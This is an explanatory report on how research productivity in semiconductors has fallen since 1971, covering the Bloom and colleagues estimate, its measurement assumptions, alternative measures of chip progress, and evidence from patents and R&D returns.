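# Declining research productivity in semiconductors and whether AI can offset it

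## Moore's law and the research behind it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is the main reason a phone today has more computing power than a 1960s mainframe. Each doubling depends on the work of scientists and engineers, and the industry has needed more and more of them to achieve it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

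No industry can keep multiplying its research staff like that forever, because the supply of trained people grows slowly. AI systems can already do part of an engineer's work. Whether they can meet the growing need for chip researchers depends partly on how fast that need grows. It also depends on what those researchers do, since AI speeds up reasoning at a desk more easily than an experiment in a factory.

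### Transistors, chips and process generations

A transistor is an electrical switch without moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. Circuits of these switches do arithmetic and store data. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, other components and the wiring between them. Manufacturers make many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc called a wafer. One wafer can hold about a hundred large processors or hundreds of thousands of simple chips, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade association of US chip firms.

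Chip factories, or fabs, build circuits in layers. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the circuit pattern onto it, wash away the film where the light fell and etch the surface underneath. Then they bombard the wafer with ions such as boron or arsenic, which change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

A process generation, which the industry also calls a node, is one version of this recipe. Generations have names such as "5-nanometer". The number once referred to the size of the transistor's gate, but BCG and SIA explain that it is now a label for a bundle of smaller features, new circuit architectures and new manufacturing methods. In July 2026, the latest process in mass production at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, was a 2-nanometer one. Its next full generation, A14, should follow in 2028. *Mass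 production of A14 process slated for 2028* (Chang, Chung and Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC expects A14 to run 10–15% faster at the same power, or to use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and to fit almost 20% more logic circuitry into the same area. A13, a smaller step scheduled for 2029, is a direct shrink of A14 that takes up 6% less area (TSMC, 2026).

### Where the two-year doubling comes from

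Gordon Moore made the original forecast in 1965 as head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and projected that the number of components per chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. Each point marked the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Cost was therefore part of the law from the start, and a chip that a laboratory could make only at enormous expense would not have counted.

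Ten years later, Moore (1975) found in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the forecast had held, and he broke the growth down by source. Sixteen annual doublings since 1959 multiply the component count by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, together 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. This third source was nearly used up, and he expected at most another factor of four from it. The other two had supplied a little over nine doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. This is close to the slower pace of one doubling every two years that Moore now predicted by the end of the decade.

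Chip companies then treated the forecast as a target and planned their research around the next doubling, which is why the Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. This may help explain why the pace stayed so steady for so long, as firms kept raising their spending to whatever the next doubling required.

Economists restate the doubling time as a growth rate. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* multiplies by *e*^(2*g*) in two years, where *e* is about 2.718. Setting this equal to 2 gives

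*g* = ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.347

or about 35% a year. After one year the chip has 41% more transistors, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The two percentages describe the same growth: 35% is the rate at each instant, and 41% is what it adds up to by the end of a year, once the new transistors have themselves become part of the base that grows. From 1971 to 2014, the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, a strict two-year doubling comes to 21.5 doublings, a factor of about three million.

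### Four kinds of research

Moore's three factors were the work of different people. Finer lines required better machines, larger chips required factories with fewer defects, and the cleverness came from the people who invented devices and laid out circuits. Chip research today divides in much the same way, into four kinds.

Device and materials researchers look for better transistors and for the substances to make them from. Much of this is basic research by universities, government laboratories and some companies, which usually publish their results. BCG and SIA estimate that 10 to 15 years pass between the first paper on a new approach and its wide use in factories. Materials suppliers also do research. A fab needs as many as 300 different inputs, and its wafers require silicon 1,000 times purer than the silicon in solar panels. Theory and simulation can narrow down the candidate materials,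 but someone still has to make and measure them.

Equipment makers develop the more than 50 types of machines that fabs use. The most important are for lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, because they limit how fine the pattern can be. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light. They cost about $150 million each in 2021, and the technology took almost four decades to get from the first demonstrations to the factory. Engineers can calculate much of a machine's behavior beforehand, but they have to run it on real wafers to confirm that it works. *Discovering the Next Breakthrough*, a page by the US equipment maker Applied Materials, describes one of the company's centers for this work, where more than 500 engineers use over 120 chipmaking tools and over 80 measuring instruments.

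Process integration means getting all the steps to work together in one factory. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC do it, as do companies such as Intel and Samsung that make chips of their own design. A wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps, and a change to one can spoil the result of another. The aim is a high yield, or share of chips that work. Experiments are slow because a wafer takes about 12 weeks to finish on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to BCG and SIA. An engineer who wants to see how a change to an early step affects a finished wafer therefore gets about three rounds a year. Teams partly compensate by running many variants in parallel and testing short stretches of the sequence separately.

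Chip design means deciding what circuits a chip should contain and how to arrange them. Designers describe the circuits in code. Electronic design automation software, sold by specialist firms, turns that code into a layout and simulates how the circuit will behave. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other companies. A new processor for a top smartphone takes hundreds of engineers several years and can cost well over $1 billion, while a chip that reuses much of an older design costs $20 million to $200 million. Designers do almost all of this work on computers until tape-out, when they send the finished design to be manufactured. If an error is discovered only in the finished chip, the chip has to be manufactured again.

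The table lists these four kinds alongside spending figures from BCG and SIA, which put the industry's research and development (R&D) spending at $92 billion in 2019. The regions shown are the 2022 leaders named in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024).

| Kind of research | Share of R&D, 2019 | Who leads | How researchers test an idea |
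|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and materials | 15–20% for basic research, 1% at materials suppliers | Universities and public laboratories; materials firms in mainland China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Make a sample and measure it |
| Lithography and other equipment | 9% | Firms in the US, the EU and Japan | Build a machine and run wafers through it |
| Process integration | 13% in wafer fabrication, 3% in packaging and testing | Taiwan and South Korea for the most advanced chips | Send wafers through the factory, for weeks or months |
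| Chip design and its software | 53% in design, 3% at suppliers of software and ready-made blocks | Firms in the US | Simulate on a computer, then manufacture |

The figure for basic research is the weakest, because BCG and SIA had no data on basic research in semiconductors and used the share typical of countries with large research budgets. The categories also overlap. TSMC, for example, gets some of its improvements by adjusting the process and the design rules together, and one variant of its 2-nanometer process, due in 2028, gains 3–4% in speed that way.

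Design consists mostly of thinking and takes more than half of the money, while the other three kinds of research depend much more on physical experiments. As an indirect check, Moris and Rhodes (2024) report in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries* that in 2021 labor made up 66% of R&D costs at makers of chips and other electronic components and 58% at makers of chip equipment. Staffing differed more. Researchers were 86% of R&D employees in the first group but only 57% in the second, where most of the rest were technicians. This is consistent with equipment research being hands-on work. But the first group mixes design with factory research, and wages also cover the hours that engineers spend beside a machine, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of chip research is thinking.

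### Research effort and research productivity

Assessing whether AI could make up for a shortage of researchers requires measures of research effort and of the progress it produces. Research effort is R&D spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of "effective researchers" a company could hire if it spent its whole R&D budget on salaries. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes it as the number of brains one can buy.

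The number of effective researchers is R&D spending divided by a wage, so it can differ widely from a headcount. The US chip and component makers in Moris and Rhodes's figures spent $47.4 billion on R&D in 2021 and had 93,000 people working on it. At an illustrative wage of $100,000, that budget equals 474,000 effective researchers, about five times the actual staff. The difference comes from spending on tools and materials, and on engineers paid well above $100,000. Bloom and colleagues see an advantage in this measure, because if a company runs out of first-rate candidates and hires weaker ones for less pay, the weaker ones count for less.

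Dividing research spending by the wage also keeps pay rises from being counted as extra research. R&D investment by the same US industry rose 32%, from $44.1 billion in 2020 to $58.3 billion in 2024, according to the official series *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* in the FRED database. If wages had risen 20% over those years, research effort would have grown by only about 10%.

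Research productivity is the proportional rate of progress divided by research effort. Suppose that transistor counts grow by 35% a year, first with 100 effective researchers and later with 1,800:

35% ÷ 100 researchers = 0.35 percentage points of growth per researcher  
35% ÷ 1,800 researchers = 0.019 percentage points of growth per researcher

Chips improve just as fast in the second case, but research productivity is one eighteenth of what it was.

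Research productivity here means proportional growth per researcher, so it can fall even when each researcher adds as much as before. Clancy illustrates this with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. When the world has 10 recipes, that is growth of 10%, and when it has 100, it is growth of 1%, although the cooks are as inventive as ever. Transistors are an extreme case. After 21.5 doublings, growth of 35% adds about three million times as many transistors per chip as it did at the beginning, so each of the 1,800 researchers adds far more of them than each of the 100 did. A fall in research productivity therefore means that the same percentage gain takes more researchers, not that researchers have become less able. Moore's law describes that percentage gain, and computer users have come to expect it.

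### New hardware

Almost all of the research described so far serves CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the silicon transistor technology used in nearly all chips today. TSMC's coming generations change the transistor's shape and how power reaches it, but they are still silicon CMOS. New hardware means computing devices that do not rely on conventional silicon CMOS. Photonic processors compute with light, sending beams through tiny channels set to multiply and add the signals. Superconducting processors run a few degrees above absolute zero, where their circuits carry current without resistance. Carbon-nanotube transistors carry current through rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick instead of through silicon.

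TSMC planned to start producing an optical component in 2026 that sits in the same package as the chip and uses light to move data between the racks of a data center. A device with this component is not new hardware in this sense, because the computing still takes place in silicon transistors.

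## How the eighteenfold rise in research effort was measured

Many economic growth models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption in several fields, and Moore's law became their best-known case. They divided the rate of progress by research effort and checked whether the result stayed the same from 1971 to 2014.

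The test needs data on both progress and the research behind it, which are hard to find together. Bloom and colleagues, quoted in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), gave up on studying the falling price of light because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. Chips are easier to study because a few dozen companies do much of the research and many of them publish their budgets.

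### A constant rate of progress

Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the number of transistors on a processor chip. They use a Wikipedia chart of transistor counts, where the points since 1971 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and set growth at 35% a year for the whole period rather than calculating it year by year. They chose the transistor count over computing performance per watt or the cost of computing because it is the original and most famous version of Moore's Law.

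Because the calculation fixes progress at 35%, an eighteenfold rise in effort necessarily means an eighteenfold fall in productivity, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from measuring effort. If growth in transistor counts had in fact slowed, for instance to 25% in 2014, productivity would have fallen further, by a factor of 25.

If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth, or 630% a year. Transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

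### The budgets of 41 companies

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues started with the R&D spending of 30 chip firms and 11 chip equipment makers from around the world. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts. The firms include Intel, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as once-familiar names such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

Some of these companies also made other products, such as Motorola's televisions and Texas Instruments' calculators, so their R&D budgets covered more than chips. To estimate how much went to chip research, Bloom and colleagues calculated the share of each company's US patents in class H01L, which covers semiconductors. If a company spent $100 million on R&D and 30% of its patents were in this class, they counted $30 million. They averaged the patent shares over several years to smooth out jumps.

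They applied these weights in two ways. In the "broad" version, they weighted only conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba, and counted all the R&D of specialist chip firms. In the "narrow" version, they weighted every company. The share of Intel's patents in the semiconductor class fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the narrow version leaves out more than nine tenths of Intel's R&D in 2010. Which version is better depends partly on whether chip design counts as research on Moore's law. Processor designers find uses for additional transistors, but they do little to make transistors smaller.

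### Why they divide by wages

To turn these budgets into effective researchers, Bloom and colleagues divided them by the average income of US men with at least a bachelor's degree, rather than by a price index, which economists use to adjust most other spending for inflation.

Adjusting research spending for prices rather than wages can make research productivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose that 1,000 researchers keep chips improving by 35% a year for several decades. Prices don't change, but wages double as the economy grows, so the research budget doubles too. Adjusted for prices, research input has doubled without any gain in the rate of progress, so research productivity appears to have halved. Dividing the budget by wages gives 1,000 researchers at both dates and constant productivity, which is the right result if the question is whether a fixed number of people can sustain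 the growth.

Bloom and colleagues derive the same result for research that uses equipment and materials as well as people. Let *A* be the level of technology, *R* research spending after adjustment for prices, and *w* the wage after the same adjustment. If each unit of spending adds a fixed amount α to the technology, then

growth rate of *A* = α*R* ÷ *A* = (α*w* ÷ *A*) × (*R* ÷ *w*)

The last term, *R* ÷ *w*, is the number of effective researchers, and the term before it is research productivity. In a steadily growing economy, wages rise in line with technology, so *w* ÷ *A* and research productivity both stay constant. Dividing growth by *R* alone would give α ÷ *A*, which falls as technology improves even when a fixed group of people can sustain the growth. The derivation assumes that the technology improves about as fast as wages rise, but transistor counts grew far faster, so for chips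 the simple example is a better argument than the algebra.

Adjusting for wages also gives a smaller increase in effort than adjusting for prices, because wages usually rise faster. The research blog Nintil rechecked the data for a smaller group, TSMC and the equipment makers, from 1995 to 2015. Their spending rose about 15-fold in unadjusted dollars. The graduate wage rose from $48,450 to $92,898, so effort rose 8.1-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil reports an 8.3-fold rise after adjusting for prices, but it mistakenly divided by 1.8 when inflation of 55.5% means dividing by about 1.56. The corrected rise is about 10-fold.

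The measured growth in effort also depends on which wage is used. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional, and the average graduate wage then rises more slowly than the pay of people good enough to do chip research. Dividing research spending by that average wage would overstate the growth in effort. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues therefore try a wage whose annual growth is one percentage point higher. Research productivity then falls by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%, or 12-fold over the whole period. With GDP per person in place of the wage, it falls by 5.6% a year, or about 11-fold.

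Nintil also questions the use of US wages for companies in Taiwan and Europe. The error could go either way. Where foreign pay rose faster than American pay, using US wages overstates the growth in research effort. But research also moved to countries where a dollar buys more engineering time, and using US wages leaves out that increase.

### The result and its range

In the baseline estimate, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Dividing 6.8% by the 35% growth in transistor counts gives 0.2, the estimate of the diminishing-returns parameter β. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, plots the same data adjusted for prices and shows spending climbing steeply until about 2000, levelling off, and rising again from 2010.

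Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation, adding up the budgets in other ways. In two of these versions, they gave half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms, such as Micron and SK Hynix, that mainly make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars. The baseline appears to be the broad version without this half weighting, since the other rows in the table cover the remaining combinations.

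| R&D included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Average yearly fall in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, half weight for conglomerates and newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, half weight for conglomerates and newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
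| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

The estimates range from 8 to 26, excluding the two rows for individual companies, though people often quote only 18. Research productivity still falls a long way in every row.

### Why Intel alone misleads

The measure of research effort includes research outside Intel, even though Intel made many of the processors on the Moore's law chart. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for only 0.4% of the research in the baseline total, and its engineers could draw on research done elsewhere. Using Intel's R&D alone would mean omitting the other 99.6% of the 1971 total and attributing the whole industry's progress to a tiny team.

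In a January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues, Intel's research effort rises 1,265-fold by 2014, before any weighting by patents. The industry's total effort rises 18-fold in the later baseline, so the remaining factor of about 70 must come from Intel's share of the total, which grew from 0.4% to somewhere near 28%. Adding AMD barely changes the result because AMD was just as young. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem in new fields, where a narrow measure of research often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

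A single company's figures can also understate the growth in research effort. Nintil found that AMD's R&D spending rose only 2.4-fold between 1996 and 2015. Graduate wages nearly doubled over those years, so AMD's research effort hardly grew. But AMD had stopped making its own chips and was using TSMC instead, so other companies were now doing part of the research its products depended on.

Nintil suspected that Intel, by far the largest spender in the data, had become worse at research and was dragging down the average. The calculation for TSMC and the equipment makers tested this, because it leaves out Intel and covers only companies that work on manufacturing. Their 8.1-fold rise in 20 years works out to more than 10% a year, faster than in the baseline. Part of the increase probably reflects TSMC's growth from a small base, so I would not read it as evidence that the baseline is too low.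 But it does make it unlikely that Intel explains the whole decline.

### Research missing from the early years

If the data omit more research in 1971 than in 2014, the rise looks steeper than it was. Successive drafts of the paper show how much this matters. The first, from December 2016, put the increase at 25-fold, according to the Marginal Revolution blog post *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016). The January 2017 draft put it at 78-fold. In that draft, Bloom and colleagues counted specialist firms and fixed shares of Motorola and Texas Instruments, but not yet AT&T, IBM and many other large companies. Unni Pillai, the economist who helped them assemble the data, had cautioned that leaving out such companies might slightly overstate the growth.

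In the September 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the conglomerates' chip research, and the increase in research effort dropped from 78-fold to 18-fold. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7% to 0.4%, which suggests that the estimated total for that year grew almost sevenfold. For the increase to come out at 18-fold, the estimated total for 2014 can have grown by only about half. Bloom and colleagues kept the figure of "more than 18 times" in their 2020 article.

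Giving the conglomerates and the newer firms half weight raises the broad estimate in the table from 18 to 26. This can happen only if these companies made up more than half of the total in 1971, and most of that share would have come from the conglomerates. The 1971 starting point therefore depends heavily on companies whose chip research Bloom and colleagues had to infer from patents. If the conglomerates did twice as much chip research in 1971 as their patents suggest, the eighteenfold rise shrinks to roughly tenfold.

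Patents are a rough guide to how a company divides its budget. A chip laboratory may file more or fewer patents per dollar than a computer laboratory, and the ratio can change over 43 years. Erdil and colleagues point out that legal changes that have little to do with research also affect patent counts. Using shares of each company's patents removes some of this problem, since a change that affects all patents equally doesn't change the shares.

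Company accounts also omit most of the research at universities and government laboratories. Those institutions' share of total research in 1971 may have been higher than the 15–20% that BCG and SIA assumed for basic research in 2019. If that share had fallen from half in 1971 to 15% in 2014, total effort would have grown about 11-fold instead of 18-fold.

These corrections could plausibly reduce the estimate by a third or a half, but the decline would disappear only if Bloom and colleagues had missed 17 of every 18 effective researchers in 1971 and none in 2014.

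### Ideas and tools from other fields

Chip researchers also benefit from work that no chip company pays for. For example, a discovery in another branch of materials science may lead to a better transistor. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers can't explain their result, because outside help makes chip researchers look more productive, yet their measured productivity fell.

This holds if help from other fields was steady or increasing. If those fields contributed more in the 1970s than in the 2010s, some of the measured decline would reflect a loss of that help. Bloom and colleagues raised this possibility in their January 2017 draft and knew of no evidence for it, but the data don't rule it out.

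Erdil and colleagues add that a count of researchers can miss improvements in their equipment, which were very large in chip research. An engineer in 2014 had far more powerful computers than any available in 1971, and software that could simulate a circuit before it was built. Measured research productivity fell despite these better tools, which slowed the decline by an unknown amount.

### What an "effective researcher" leaves out

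The number of effective researchers is the cost of keeping Moore's law going, expressed in years of graduate pay, so companies did not necessarily employ 18 times as many people in 2014 as in 1971. The number of staff rose by less if companies spent a growing share of their budgets on machines and test wafers, or if chip engineers' pay rose faster than that of other graduates. We therefore cannot work out from the estimate alone how many more people the work requires.

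The lower pay of weaker researchers may also not fully reflect differences in ability. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the last researcher a company hires can be less productive than the average one in ways that dividing spending by a wage does not capture. If so, true research effort grew more slowly than the spending figures suggest, and productivity fell by less.

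Two teams may also pursue the same idea without knowing it, so doubling the number of researchers might not double research output. Economists model this by making output proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, the duplication parameter. In the baseline, λ is 1, so twice as many researchers produce twice as much. With λ = 0.75, they produce only 68% more, since 2^0.75 is about 1.68.

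Bloom and colleagues prefer λ = 1 because their wage adjustment already accounts for some of the loss from hiring weaker researchers, and because they expect less duplication when research expands over decades than when it doubles in a single year. Economists also disagree about the right value, which could even exceed 1 if researchers benefit from having more colleagues. An appendix to the 2017 version repeats the calculation with λ = 0.75. Research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and takes 14 years to halve instead of ten. Over the whole period it falls about ninefold instead of eighteenfold, and duplication accounts for the difference. Duplication depends on how many people work at once, while the remaining decline depends on how far the technology has already come.

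We can also combine the assumptions most favorable to constant productivity. On the narrow measure, research productivity falls by 4.8% a year. Replacing the graduate wage with GDP per person lowers this by 1.2 percentage points to 3.6%, and setting λ at 0.75 lowers it to 2.7%. At that rate, research productivity falls about threefold between 1971 and 2014 and halves every 26 years.

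## What other measures of progress show

The eighteenfold fall in research productivity depends on the measure of progress as well as the measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues defined progress as percentage growth in transistors per chip. Using absolute gains, prices, performance or patents instead can lead to a different conclusion about the same decades.

### Percentages and absolute gains

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. He counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The draft he was responding to estimated that research effort had risen 25-fold. DeLong asked why anyone should be surprised that the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million times the original density, takes 25 times as many researchers as the first.

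In absolute terms, growth of 35% added about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, so each effective researcher added about 165,000 times as many.

The estimate is consistent with this. Bloom and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2020 article that "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply, are getting harder to find", which is a claim about sustaining a percentage rate. In a second comment, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, DeLong accepted that progress is getting harder in their "level-log specification" and asked why that should be the benchmark. In this specification, a fixed level of research adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the technology, and so improves the technology itself by a fixed percentage.

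Both benchmarks are special cases of one equation, in which *A* is the transistor count and δ a constant:

growth rate of *A* = δ × researchers ÷ *A*^β

The diminishing-returns parameter, β, is 0 if a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate. It is 1 if each researcher adds a fixed number of transistors, in which case keeping up Moore's law to 2014 would have taken three million times the effort. It actually took 18 times the effort, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2.

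Absolute gains are the better guide to whether chip researchers have become less capable, and the researchers clearly haven't. Percentages are more useful for planning, because a company can use them to work out how much more research it must pay for to reach the next doubling on time. Whether AI can make up for a shortage of researchers is a planning question, so percentages suit it better. Neither measure shows what a transistor is worth to its user, and DeLong suspects that innovations add less to the well-being of people who are already rich.

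### Density, cost and performance

Using another measure of progress often doesn't change the result. Suppose some property of chips improved by a steady 20% a year, instead of 35%, while research effort grew 18-fold. Growth per researcher would still fall by a factor of 18, because the growth rate is the same in the first year and the last. The result would differ only if the measure's growth rate changed over the period, and that rate would have to rise by a factor of 18 to keep research productivity constant.

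Density, the number of transistors per unit of area, leaves out the gains from making chips larger. In Moore's breakdown of growth from 1959 to 1975, components per chip grew at a continuously compounded rate of 69% a year, or 51% without the contribution of larger chips.

The cost per transistor, which is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of transistors on it, can stop falling even while density rises. If a new process fits 20% more transistors on a wafer but the finished wafer costs 20% more, each transistor costs the same as before. Moore's original standard included cost, so this would not have counted as progress.

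Computation per dollar and per watt are closer to what buyers pay for. They also reflect the work of designers who turn additional transistors into faster processors, so a calculation that uses them should count design research too. Nintil criticizes the list of chip companies in the original data for a mismatch of this kind, asking whether Broadcom or Analog Devices has ever put a chip on the Moore's law chart. These companies' research has little to do with how many transistors fit on a processor, but some of it may belong in a calculation based on performance. The narrow estimate of an eightfold rise in research effort suits density better, and the broad estimate of an 18-fold rise suits performance.

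### Prices adjusted for quality

Economists often measure progress in chips by how fast the price of a chip of a given quality falls. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) built a quality-adjusted price index for microprocessors, which made up about half of US semiconductor shipments. The index stayed close to the official producer price index until 2004 and then fell faster. From 2008 to 2013, it fell by 43% a year, while the official index fell by 8% a year.

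In the 2017 version of the paper, Byrne and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in how Intel set its prices. The official index follows the price of each model over time, which works if the price of an old chip drops when a better one appears. During the 2000s, Intel's list prices began to change much less over a chip's life. If Intel sells a processor for $300 and a year later introduces one twice as fast at the same price, without cutting the price of the old one, an index that follows each model shows no change, although a buyer now gets twice the speed for the same money. Byrne and colleagues instead used a "hedonic" index, which estimates how a chip's price depends on its characteristics and then tracks the price of a chip of constant quality.

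If prices fall by 43% in a year, a dollar's worth of performance then costs 57 cents, so performance per dollar rises by 75%, or 56% in continuous growth. The official index implies only 8%. Using 56% instead of the 35% growth in transistors makes research productivity around 2010 look 1.6 times as high, while using 8% makes it look only a quarter as high.

Even the faster growth rate of 56% a year is hard to reconcile with constant research productivity. With 18 times the research effort of 1971, productivity would have stayed constant only if performance per dollar had been growing by about 3% a year in 1971 (56% ÷ 18). That is unlikely, because transistor counts were doubling every two years at the time.

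Falling prices can also reflect shrinking profits. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, raises this possibility for an earlier period of steep declines, because Intel dominated the processor market. If a chip costs $50 to make and competition pushes its price from $100 to $70, the index falls by 30% without any technical progress. A price index therefore measures customers' gains better than researchers' progress.

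### After 2014

TSMC's plans give some idea of the pace since the original estimate ended. The company's A14 process, due in 2028, should fit almost 20% more logic into a given area than the 2-nanometer process it was using in 2026. Spread over two years, this is growth of

ln 1.2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.09

or 9% a year. A doubling of density in two years would need 35%.

The same generation looks better by other measures. TSMC expects it to use 25–30% less power at unchanged speed, which means 33–43% more computation per watt, or 14–18% a year. At unchanged power, it expects a 10–15% gain in speed, or 5–7% a year. Computation per watt can grow faster than the manufacturing process alone allows because AI chip designers can also improve it, for example with circuits specialized for the multiplications that AI models need.

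| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (Moore) | 1959–1975 | 69% |
| Components per unit of area (Moore) | 1959–1975 | 51% |
| Transistors per processor (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 35% |
| Processor performance per dollar, adjusted for quality (Byrne and colleagues) | 2008–2013 | 56% |
| Processor performance per dollar, official price index | 2008–2013 | 8% |
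| Logic density, one TSMC generation | 2026–2028, planned | 9% |
| Computation per watt at the same speed, one TSMC generation | 2026–2028, planned | 14–18% |

Research spending kept rising. Among US makers of chips and other electronic components, research effort grew by about 10% from 2020 to 2024, or 2.4% a year, if wages rose by 20%. This is well below the 6.7% a year of 1971 to 2014, but it leaves out TSMC, Samsung and the European and Japanese equipment makers. The two rates can serve as a low and a high assumption for the industry as a whole from 2014 to 2026:

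Low: 18 × *e*^(0.024 × 12) ≈ 24 times the effort of 1971  
High: 18 × *e*^(0.067 × 12) ≈ 40 times the effort of 1971

If progress had continued at an unchanged rate, research productivity would by now have fallen 24- to 40-fold. But density growth appears to have slowed from about 25% a year to 9%. The 25% figure assumes that density supplied the same share of the later 35% annual growth in components as in Moore's breakdown, about 73%. This slowdown makes the fall in research productivity about 2.8 times as large, or roughly 67- to 110-fold.

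This extrapolation is rough because it rests on a wage assumption and one company's forecast for one generation. Manufacturers can also still raise the number of transistors in a product by putting several pieces of silicon into one package. But a slower rise in density makes the decline in research productivity steeper, so the years since 2014 show no sign that it has ended.

### Patents per dollar of research

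Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. They argue that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, which also depends on other things. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives an example from farming. Researchers might keep breeding better seeds, but farmers might not plant them because they don't know about them or are wary of the risk. Crop yields would then stagnate even though the research was succeeding.

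*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps by linking US patents to Census Bureau records of private US employers from 1977 to 2021. It first examines how many patents firms get from their research, and then how patents relate to the firms' growth.

Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Adjusting for wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would probably show a larger increase. Among publicly listed companies, however, the ratio ended slightly lower than it began. These companies' share of US patents also fell from 63% to 55%, so studies that rely on their financial accounts miss a growing part of invention.

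When a firm increases its R&D, its patents also rise by more than they used to. In the late 1970s, 10% more R&D was associated with about 2.5% more patents (an elasticity of 0.26), compared with almost 5% more in 2012–2016 (an elasticity of 0.48). The comparison is within firms, so it doesn't simply reflect inventive firms spending more. It doesn't prove that the spending caused the patents, since a promising discovery could raise both, but this effect would have had to grow steadily to produce the upward trend.

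A patent count can include many trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also looked at citations from other firms and at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to R&D spending, although breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period and then partly fell back. They also tested for a decline in patenting that changes in research spending could not explain, and found a clear one in only two of 18 versions of the test. One of the two was the most direct version, which relates the number of patents to reported R&D.

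These findings conflict less with falling research productivity than they first appear to, because patents per dollar measures the number of new patents, not the growth rate of the patent stock. Suppose a firm holds 100 patents and adds 10 a year. Later it holds 1,000, spends twice as much on research and adds 30 a year. Its patents per dollar have risen by half, but its stock of patents now grows by 3% a year instead of 10%. Fort and colleagues also note that more patents a year need not mean faster growth in ideas. They find that the growth rate of the total US patent stock rose, with large swings. But R&D spending rose 2.9-fold, so research productivity, as defined for Moore's law, would have stayed constant only if the growth rate had risen by the same factor.

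The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The growth that patents don't account for did decline, starting in the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas. They also note that US companies increasingly design products at home and make them abroad, while the data cover only sales by their US establishments. Chip companies that design in the US and manufacture in Taiwan are an example.

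### Returns to research and faster obsolescence

Patents are only one sign of useful research. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) instead measures how R&D relates to the productivity of US factories, using about 670,000 annual observations from 1976 to 2018. Productivity here means the output not explained by labor, equipment and materials.

In the years up to 1991, doubling a firm's R&D was associated with its factories being about 0.7% more productive a year later. In 2008–2018, the gain was about 1.3%. Ando and colleagues got nearly the same numbers when they used only the part of R&D predicted by changes in tax credits, which they did to check that the link wasn't simply due to successful firms spending more.

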